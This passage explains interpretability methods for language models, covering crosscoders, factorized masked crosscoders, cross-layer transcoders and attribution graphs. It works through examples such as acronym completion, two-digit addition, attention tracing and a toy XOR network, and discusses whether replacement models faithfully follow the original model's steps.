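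A gradual rise is also ambiguous, because a later layer may only be amplifying what an earlier one produced. Lindsey and colleagues say resolving this would probably require analyzing the circuits that produce such features. For example, one could remove the earlier layer's contribution and check whether the later layer still contributes to the feature.

### Features that write everywhere but read from one or two layers

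The ambiguity in the two-layer example, where the same decoder norms fit two different ways of reading, matters in practice. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) report in *fmxcoders*, an ICML paper, that features in standard crosscoders write about equally to many layers but depend on only one or two of them.

They measure this with two scores. Norm coherence is the sum of a feature's decoder norms divided by the largest of them. With L layers, it ranges from 1, if the feature writes to one layer only, to L, if it writes to all of them equally. Functional coherence has the same form but uses a different quantity:

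1. Run the crosscoder on the activations of all L layers and record the feature's strength.
2. Replace one layer's activations with zeros, run the crosscoder again, and record the relative change in strength.
3. Average this change over many tokens, and repeat for every layer.
4. Divide the sum of the L averages by the largest one.

In the earlier example, norm coherence is 2 for both choices of reading vectors. If the feature reads half its strength from each layer, zeroing either layer changes the strength by 0.5, so functional coherence is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If the feature reads all its strength from layer 1, the changes are 1 and 0, and functional coherence is 1.

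Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features each on eight consecutive middle layers of four language models. For Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. The even decoder norms are consistent with the peaks in the 18-layer model, because eight neighboring layers are only a third of Pythia-410M and a broad peak looks nearly flat over that range.

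Low functional coherence doesn't mean that a concept exists in only one or two layers. If eight layers carry the same information, the crosscoder can read it from any one of them and still reconstruct the others. A weakly causal crosscoder has a functional coherence of exactly 1 by design. The finding still undermines the idea that standard crosscoders detect features by combining evidence from many layers. It also illustrates a general limit discussed in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), that accurate reconstruction alone can't show which of several underlying explanations is right.

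### Sharing weights and hiding layers

Demou and colleagues blame the low scores partly on the crosscoder's independent weights. Nothing ties a feature's reading vector at layer 8 to its reading vector at layer 9, although activations at neighboring layers are closely related. Their factorized masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder, builds all these vectors from shared parts. In the simpler of its two versions, number j of feature i's reading vector at layer l is

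Eⱼᵢₗ = Σᵣ Wⱼᵣ Uᵢᵣ Vₗᵣ

Each part r consists of a direction (W), a weight for every feature (U) and a profile over layers (V). A feature's weight sets how much of that part goes into its reading vectors at all layers together. The decoder has the same structure, with its own parameters. The main experiments use a version called a tensor ring, which allows features to have more varied profiles over layers.

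This factorization can leave the crosscoder the same size. For Pythia-410M, a standard encoder has 8 × 1,024 × 16,384 weights, or about 134 million. The simpler fmxcoder uses 7,707 parts, which gives it almost exactly the same number of weights. Any difference in performance therefore comes from how the weights depend on one another, not from how many there are.

The second change is to randomly mask layers during training. Each layer's activations have a 5% chance of being hidden from the encoder for any given token, so with eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer hidden. A feature that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favors features that can use other layers too.

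Masking and factorization together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither raised it alone. Demou and colleagues suggest that masking creates pressure to use more layers, while the shared parts let a feature extend to a layer it didn't previously use.

They also tested how well single features match known categories, such as the topic of a news article or the language of a text. For each category, they chose the one feature that identified it best and calculated its F1 score on new examples. These are the averages over six tasks, as percentages:

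| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoders performed much better than the standard crosscoder on every model. Their squared reconstruction error was also about 25–50% lower, though on Gemma 2 2B the SAE had a lower error (1.58) than either the unmasked fmxcoder (2.03) or the standard crosscoder (3.29).

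But the version without masking has the best F1 scores, and its functional coherence is no higher than a standard crosscoder's. Masking raises coherence but lowers F1 by 5 to 9 points. So the better classification comes from sharing weights, and these results give no evidence that reading from more layers improves it.

Reading from more layers may still make features more meaningful. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the features with the highest functional coherence responded to concepts such as US states and cities (a score of 6.9) or verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" (7.1). Features that scored 1.0 responded to digits or closing brackets. This difference would make sense if a digit is easy to recognize from any one layer, while a more abstract concept benefits from several.

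To check this on a larger scale, Demou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini classify each feature as standing for a concept or only a surface pattern. For GPT-2 small, it labeled 160 features as concepts in the standard crosscoder and 2,045 in the masked fmxcoder. For Pythia-1.4B, the count rose from 399 to 1,195. The number of surface features also rose on three of the four models, so some of the gain comes from more features having any recognizable pattern. The comparison doesn't include unmasked fmxcoders, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from masking. The researchers warn that the model's labels are not always reliable, and they trained each version only once per model.

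### Other work on shared features in 2026

A single set of strengths may also suit some layers much better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an acausal crosscoder that covers 17 points in a small story-writing model. One test measured how much of an MLP layer's contribution to the model's performance remains when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The share fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, a failure that an average over layers would have hidden. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better.

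Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, avoid the shared strengths. Each layer has its own dictionary, and their method learns to predict, from the active features at one layer, which features will be active at the next and how strongly. Training starts at the model's output and works backward one layer at a time. A feature can therefore narrow or split in later layers, as the "left" feature in BERT did, and still be linked across layers.

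In eight language models, these links between neighboring layers were stronger than with the other dictionary methods tested, including crosscoders. But training directly rewards such links, so Kaneko and colleagues give more weight to experiments that changed or removed features and measured the effect on the model's output.

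## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), unlike an acausal crosscoder, is suited to tracing computations because each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict only the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replace a language model's MLPs with CLT features, then draw an attribution graph that shows how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's next token.

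### The transcoder and its loss

Let xˡ be the residual stream that the MLP of layer l reads, and yˡ the MLP's output. The strengths of the features at layer l are

zˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

The encoder matrix Eˡ holds one reading vector per feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature, and otherwise outputs zero. The prediction for the MLP adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

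ŷˡ = D¹ˡz¹ + D²ˡz² + … + Dˡˡzˡ

Here Dᵏˡ is the decoder matrix from the features of layer k to the output of layer l. A feature therefore has one reading vector but a separate writing vector for each layer it can affect. Training fits all the layers together by minimizing

Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ)

The second sum covers the features of all layers. The vector dᵢ is feature i's writing vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1. When c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ reaches 3, tanh is 0.995, so a stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. The loss therefore penalizes the number of active features more than their strength. The penalty also uses the joint length of the writing vectors, which in a crosscoder favors features spread over many layers.

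Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. These are the results for the largest:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Reconstruction error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

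These errors are averages over layers, so they can hide large differences between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. When they allowed exactly ten active features in every layer, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then pooled the features of all layers and kept the 360 with the largest total output for each token. Most of the middle layers now had 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer had fewer than one on average. But this lowered the overall error only from 27.6% to 27.1%.

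The gap to JumpReLU was larger. Their JumpReLU version had an error of 32.2% even though it used 452 features per token, and 41% of its features had stopped firing. Tuning may be as much to blame as JumpReLU itself, since they used a different sparsity penalty from Ameisen and colleagues and found the results sensitive to its weight. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025), a joint report from five organizations, found that JumpReLU worked best for CLTs on GPT-2, though it needed more tuning than the alternatives.

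### From the transcoder to a replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Attention layers work as usual. Errors can build up because features at layer 10, for example, were trained on the original model's residual stream but now read one altered by errors from earlier layers.

Ameisen and colleagues checked how often the replacement model and the original model agree on the most likely next token. They selected prompts on which the original is right but less than 80% confident, which leaves out tokens that are easy to guess. On these prompts, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original 50% of the time, so an explanation based on this replacement model would often account for an answer that the original did not give.

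They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, which differs from the general one in two ways:

1. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values from the original model's run on the prompt.
2. At every layer and token, it adds an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's prediction.

For example, if an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the CLT predicts (2.5, 1), the error term is the constant (0.5, 0). With these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt.

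The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because a CLT that predicted zero everywhere would also match, with the error terms making up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. To find out whether the local model works the same way as the original, researchers have to perturb both and compare the results.

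### Edges and the sum they form

With the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, everything between one MLP and the next is linear. A vector that a feature writes to the stream can stay at its token, or attention heads can carry it to later tokens. A head multiplies the vector by its attention fraction and its OV matrix. Adding up all the routes from one place to another, including those through several heads in a row, gives a single matrix J.

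Now take a source feature s with strength zₛ and a target feature t with reading vector eₜ. At each layer l, the source writes zₛdₛˡ, and Jₗ carries this to the place where the target reads. The edge from s to t is therefore

zₛ × wₛₜ, where wₛₜ = Σₗ eₜ · Jₗdₛˡ

The sum runs from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target's.

Suppose a source at layer 1 has strength 2 and writes (1, 0) to layer 1 and (0.5, 0) to layer 2, and a target at layer 3 reads with (1, 0). If both are at the same token and only the residual stream connects them, the edge is 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3. If the source is at an earlier token, an attention head must carry the signal. A layer-3 head that gives the earlier token 40% of its attention and copies vectors unchanged would make the edge 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

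The target's preactivation, its value before JumpReLU, is hₜ = eₜ · x. The stream x is itself a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and error terms, each carried to the target by a fixed matrix. Taking the dot product with eₜ term by term gives

hₜ = the sum of all edges into t

Embeddings and error terms also have edges, which are computed from their own vectors instead of a feature's output. If a target feature has an edge of 3 from another feature, −0.5 from an embedding and 0.3 from an error term, its preactivation is the sum, 2.8. The target feature is active if its threshold is below 2.8.

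*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders and attention heads to build graphs that are linear for a given input. Ameisen and colleagues added error nodes and features that write to several layers. The nodes in their graphs represent token embeddings, active features, error terms and possible next tokens.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a computation can't be traced back past it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. The text was unlike most of the CLT's training data, which is probably why the CLT's predictions were poor.

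Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features.

Attribution graphs have no nodes for inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because these features are off, but the graph doesn't contain them. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work well when someone already suspects what might be missing, but the CLT has tens of millions of other inactive features.

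### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A node's direct edge to the answer is a poor guide to its importance, because an early feature may affect the answer only through later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up each node's influence on the answer along every path.

They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all the edges into the same node, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² cover paths of two steps, those of A³ paths of three steps, and so on. Total influence is

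B = A + A² + A³ + …

Because edges only run forward, the series eventually stops. It equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which a computer can calculate directly.

Consider a graph with three nodes: a word, a feature and a possible next token. The feature's only input is the word, so that share is 1. The next token has an edge of 3 from the feature and −1 from the word, which become shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The word also reaches the next token through the feature, with an influence of 1 × 0.75:

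| Influence on the next token | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the word | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| From the feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The word has more influence than the feature, although its direct edge is smaller. The calculation ignores signs, so the word's direct edge counts toward the total even though it lowers the token's score. Influence indicates how much a node matters, but the original edges are needed to see whether it raises or lowers the score.

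If an error node supplies a fifth of the feature's input, the word's influence falls to 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.85, and the error node has the other 0.15. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the words of the prompt, here 0.85. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit to nodes that get only some of their input from error nodes. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.

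On 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, the best CLT from Zhuo and colleagues had an average completeness score of 0.90 but a replacement score of only 0.62. Small losses at each step can produce a gap like this, because if each of five steps keeps 90% of the influence, 59% remains after the fifth.

Pruning uses the same influence values. By default, the researchers rank the nodes and keep the most influential ones that together account for 80% of the total influence on the answer. They then score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the edges that cover 98% of the rest. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Keeping less makes the graph easier to read but less complete, as it did for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

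| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score, counting pruned nodes as errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can also be small because the CLT uses few features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compares the two approaches and recommends combining them by training the CLT with about five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have.

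### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the name of an invented organization. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG", which is a single token, so the model must determine all three letters in one step.

The computation starts with features on the words. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to different spellings and contexts of the word. For this prompt, only its first letter, D, matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore group them by hand into one "supernode", and do the same with the features on "Analytics" and "Group".

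Attention heads then carry information from the three words to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that favor tokens with the right letter in the right place: D first, A second, G third. These feed "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, and the "say DAG" features raise the score of "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the answer through attention heads alone. Other features, which detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there, raise the score further.

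The graph predicts that "say DA_" depends on both "Digital" and "Analytics". When the researchers reversed the sign of either word's features in the original model, "say DA_" weakened.

Individual features are often too specific to use alone, so researchers group them by hand, which takes time and judgment. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A box labeled "say 'during'" can therefore stand for different features in different graphs, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

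"National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. The graph treats these as fixed, so it cannot show this effect.

### What fixed attention leaves out

For some prompts, the most important part of the explanation is where the attention heads attend. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. Older work on induction heads had already explained this kind of attention, so in this respect the graph explains less than that work did.

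The gap is worse for multiple-choice questions. When the model chooses option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to the attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is the product of the current token's stream, a fixed matrix W and the other token's stream. If SAEs write both streams as sums of features, multiplying out gives

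score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢkⱼ (uᵢ · Wvⱼ)

Here qᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the current token (the query side), and kⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the other token (the key side). Further terms come from biases and from what the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features. If the features have strengths 2 and 3 and the matrix gives the pair a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the pair's whole contribution so, unlike the edges of an attribution graph, these contributions can't be divided between the two features.

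Researchers also need to know which attention heads contribute to a given edge. This is difficult with a CLT because an edge can run through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by putting an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They can then calculate each head's share of the edge, but they lose the linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide.

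For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers the missing steps. One set of heads moves the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, through pairs of "first name" and "title before a name" features. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of these heads, Claude stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common aunts' names instead.

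On the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on option B. The researchers tested this by weakening those features on B and adding them to other options, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully explain how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated color fits, and others when it doesn't. Unexpectedly, the model doesn't seem to work out the color first and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

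The extension still doesn't fully explain attention. The softmax weighs each token's score against the others, so a head may attend to a word because the alternatives scored low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores but have no automatic way to find the alternatives that matter.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components, without first training a dictionary. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, applies the method of Kamath and colleagues to a head that attends by rhyme. The head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", and the article finds a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line where an ordinary induction head would need a matching word. The OpenMOSS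 team at Fudan University adds attention nodes directly to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can generate these graphs online for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but part of the direct connection between two features at the same token is the same for all prompts, as with per-layer transcoders. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), this part, called the virtual weight, is the dot product of the target feature's reading vector with the sum of the source feature's writing vectors for the layers in between.

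Many virtual weights are misleading because millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight by chance even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and examined their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together.

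Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by

(average of zₛzₜ) ÷ (average of zₜ)

The averages are over many tokens, so pairs of features that never fire together score zero. This makes a feature's list of connections much easier to interpret, but it hides suppression. A feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as its target, so the corrected weight is small however strong the connection is.

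Another solution is to study a narrow task. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. In 36 + 59, one pathway combines the final digits 6 and 9 to find that the answer ends in 5, others estimate the answer's size, and together they produce 95.

The pathways rely on "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The additive preactivation explains why an intermediate step like this is necessary. Imagine a single feature that detects a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, so that it is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because each number makes a separate contribution to the preactivation h,

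h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also fire incorrectly for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Detecting the sum correctly takes at least two steps.

### Open tools and replications

Anthropic released the interface for its graphs but not its training code, so other groups had to build their own. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows program released Circuit Tracer, which first supported per-layer transcoders and later also CLTs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released a separate library. By the time *The Circuits Research Landscape* was published, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. *The Circuits Research Landscape* says the replications reproduced many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing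 or impossible to interpret. Often there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

The report also warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup tables for particular combinations of numbers, which may reproduce the answers without revealing the general method.

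*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a task with a known mechanism. When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it favors numbers above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, which used 79 features per token and matched the model's next token 59% of the time.

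The graph identified relevant features without the careful experiments of the original study, but these features had less clear-cut roles than the neurons. The feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" promoted late years mostly regardless of the starting year, so it could favor 62 even after 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was exactly 11. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was also active between opposites, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire chose these features from a single prompt, and acknowledges that averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

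Training has become more practical since then. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open library that handles training, feature labeling and graphs. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their CLT for the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base. They also made each training step 2.9 times as fast by processing only the active features.

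Other groups have applied attribution graphs to models that process images, so far with per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds these graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images and text as input, and relies on human experts to extract the final circuit from each graph.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise over several steps. It traces what activates a chosen feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at a single step. The transcoders also receive the step number, because the activations change as the noise is removed. Each graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on one H100 and covers only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

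The graphs show that early steps depend mostly on the text prompt and later ones on the emerging picture, which researchers already knew from other methods. In a more demanding test, Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to try to overcome the model's tendency to give certain objects a particular color. People judged the results without knowing which images had been altered. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active at the same time.

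## Whether cross-layer features follow the model's real steps

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so it explains the original only if the two work in the same way. Similar outputs don't establish this. When Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 of FLUX.1's MLPs with transcoders at once, the model still generated qualitatively the same images for 512 prompts. This is good evidence that the transcoders preserve what the image depends on, but the replacement model could have produced the same images by a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a behavioral test cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output in the test.

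Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through quite different steps. SAEs are less exposed to this problem because they don't model how an MLP computes its output. Transcoders do model this, and they can be wrong about the computation even if they predict every output accurately. Per-layer transcoders have some protection because they must reproduce each layer's true output from that layer's own input. Olah notes that two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program.

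A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has to match every layer's output, but this requirement does less to make it follow the model's steps. It can predict the output of layer 10 from features that read at layer 1 and skip whatever the model did in between.

### Perturbing the model and its replacement

A better test is to change something inside the original model and check whether the graph predicted the consequences. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence values in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked all the effects correctly. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its direct edge or activation strength did.

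Removing a CLT feature from every layer it writes to could count the same effect twice. If the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, removing its contribution from layer 2 may already change what layer 3 computes, before its contribution to layer 3 is removed as well. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance for a short range of layers, hold them fixed, and let only later layers respond. In this test, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two.

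This procedure makes some of the agreement almost automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the answer's score. With attention frozen, removing A is nearly certain to weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same writing and reading vectors. Only the effects on C and the answer test whether the model behaves as the graph predicts. The correlation of 0.72 may therefore be partly due to pairs like A and B, for which agreement was nearly certain.

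In a second set of experiments, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. They made the same change to both, such as altering an early feature or adding a random direction to the residual stream, and measured how the activations changed at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the activation changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

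The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its size could become very wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization factors cause the size errors, since the original model rescales its residual stream after a perturbation and the local replacement model doesn't. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

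Per-layer transcoders scored about the same as cross-layer transcoders on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over later layers. So these experiments don't show that either design is more faithful overall.

The interventions in individual case studies were more successful, but they were less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, often set them to negative multiples of their original values, and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. Such an experiment can confirm that one group of features promotes another, but not the size of any particular edge. The researchers accept that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

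### The Copenhagen chain

Some differences between the replacement model and the original may come from the design of the CLT. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". In the graph made with per-layer transcoders, one path includes a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace the whole chain.

There is a good argument for representing a chain of repeated features as one cross-layer feature. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, so an early signal becomes relatively weaker unless later layers write it again. If the chain only maintains the "Copenhagen" signal in this way, one feature describes it well and spares the reader six repetitions. It also reduces the risk that a single missing feature will prevent the reader from tracing the signal back to the prompt.

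But the per-layer graph contains more than repetition. In it, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. They can't assume that it does, because the per-layer graph also describes a replacement model.

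### A two-step network that a CLT reduces to one step

To find out whether a CLT can really miss a step, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built one by setting its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has a residual stream and two MLP layers, but no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

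e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, neurons e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when the first XOR is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for the second. The four neurons sum to 2 only when both XORs are true, and i is 1 only in that case. Each of these values has its own slot in the residual stream.

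Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on the 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the two layers' outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders kept both steps. Their layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the whole expression was true.

With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT stopped using layer-1 features. Eight layer-0 features predicted the outputs of both layers, using a separate set of writing vectors for each layer. Together, these features formed a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the values that depended on it.

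A simplified version shows why one step is enough. Consider the feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum before subtracting 3 is 4, so the feature equals 1. For the other 15 inputs, the sum is 2 or less, so the feature is off. Three similar features cover the other true cases. Adding all four gives the correct value of i for every input without computing a XOR b at any step.

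Cutting the connection between the two layers makes the real network and the CLT give different values for i. If layer 1 receives zeros in place of e, f, g and h, the real network computes ReLU(−1) = 0, so i is 0 for every input. In the CLT, i is computed directly from a, b, c and d, so it should still be 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1).

Lange and colleagues recommend this test, inter-layer ablation, for distinguishing a two-step circuit from cross-layer superposition. If several layers compute one feature in parallel, cutting the connection between them should do little damage to the output. Removing a single neuron is less informative, because it can damage the output in both cases.

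The test is much harder to carry out in a language model, where researchers would first have to find the part of one layer's output that the next layer uses. The result is also harder to interpret, because a layer that only amplifies an earlier layer's signal still depends on receiving it. A Copenhagen chain that did nothing but amplify would therefore still change when that signal was cut.

Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions in which two layers write to judge whether the later layer is computing something new. They argue that it is if the earlier layer's direction is largely perpendicular to the later layer's output. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder experiments suggest some caution, since MLPs seemed to pass on many existing features along a new direction without otherwise changing them.

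### Why the training objective favors shortcuts

Both descriptions of the XOR network reconstruct it perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. Either way, the CLT needs active features at layer 0 to predict that layer's output. To follow the real steps, it would also need an active feature at layer 1 whenever the answer is true. The shortcut only needs a second writing vector for each of the layer-0 features.

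Another writing vector adds little to the usual penalty, which depends on the joint length of all of a feature's writing vectors. If a feature writes to 16 layers with a norm of 1 at each, the joint length is √16 = 4, whereas the norms add up to 16. Extending the feature to a 17th layer raises the joint length only from 4 to 4.12. A separate feature that wrote only to that layer, at the same strength, would have a length of 1.

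Some CLTs replace the penalty with TopK, which limits only the number of active features, so extra writing vectors are not penalized. The version by Zhuo and colleagues keeps the features with the largest total output, so writing to more layers even makes a feature more likely to be selected.

The problem may be less severe in real models than in the toy model, because a shallow description usually needs many more units than a deep one. An AND of ten XORs takes only 21 neurons in a network built like the one above, but a lookup table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. At some point the CLT should run out of features and have to learn the intermediate steps, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts of this kind may be infeasible in higher dimensions. But the pressure toward sparsity limits the number of features active on each input, not the size of the dictionary.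 A table with a thousand entries can satisfy it as long as few of them are active together, and commercial-scale CLTs have tens of millions of features.

### Early features in language models

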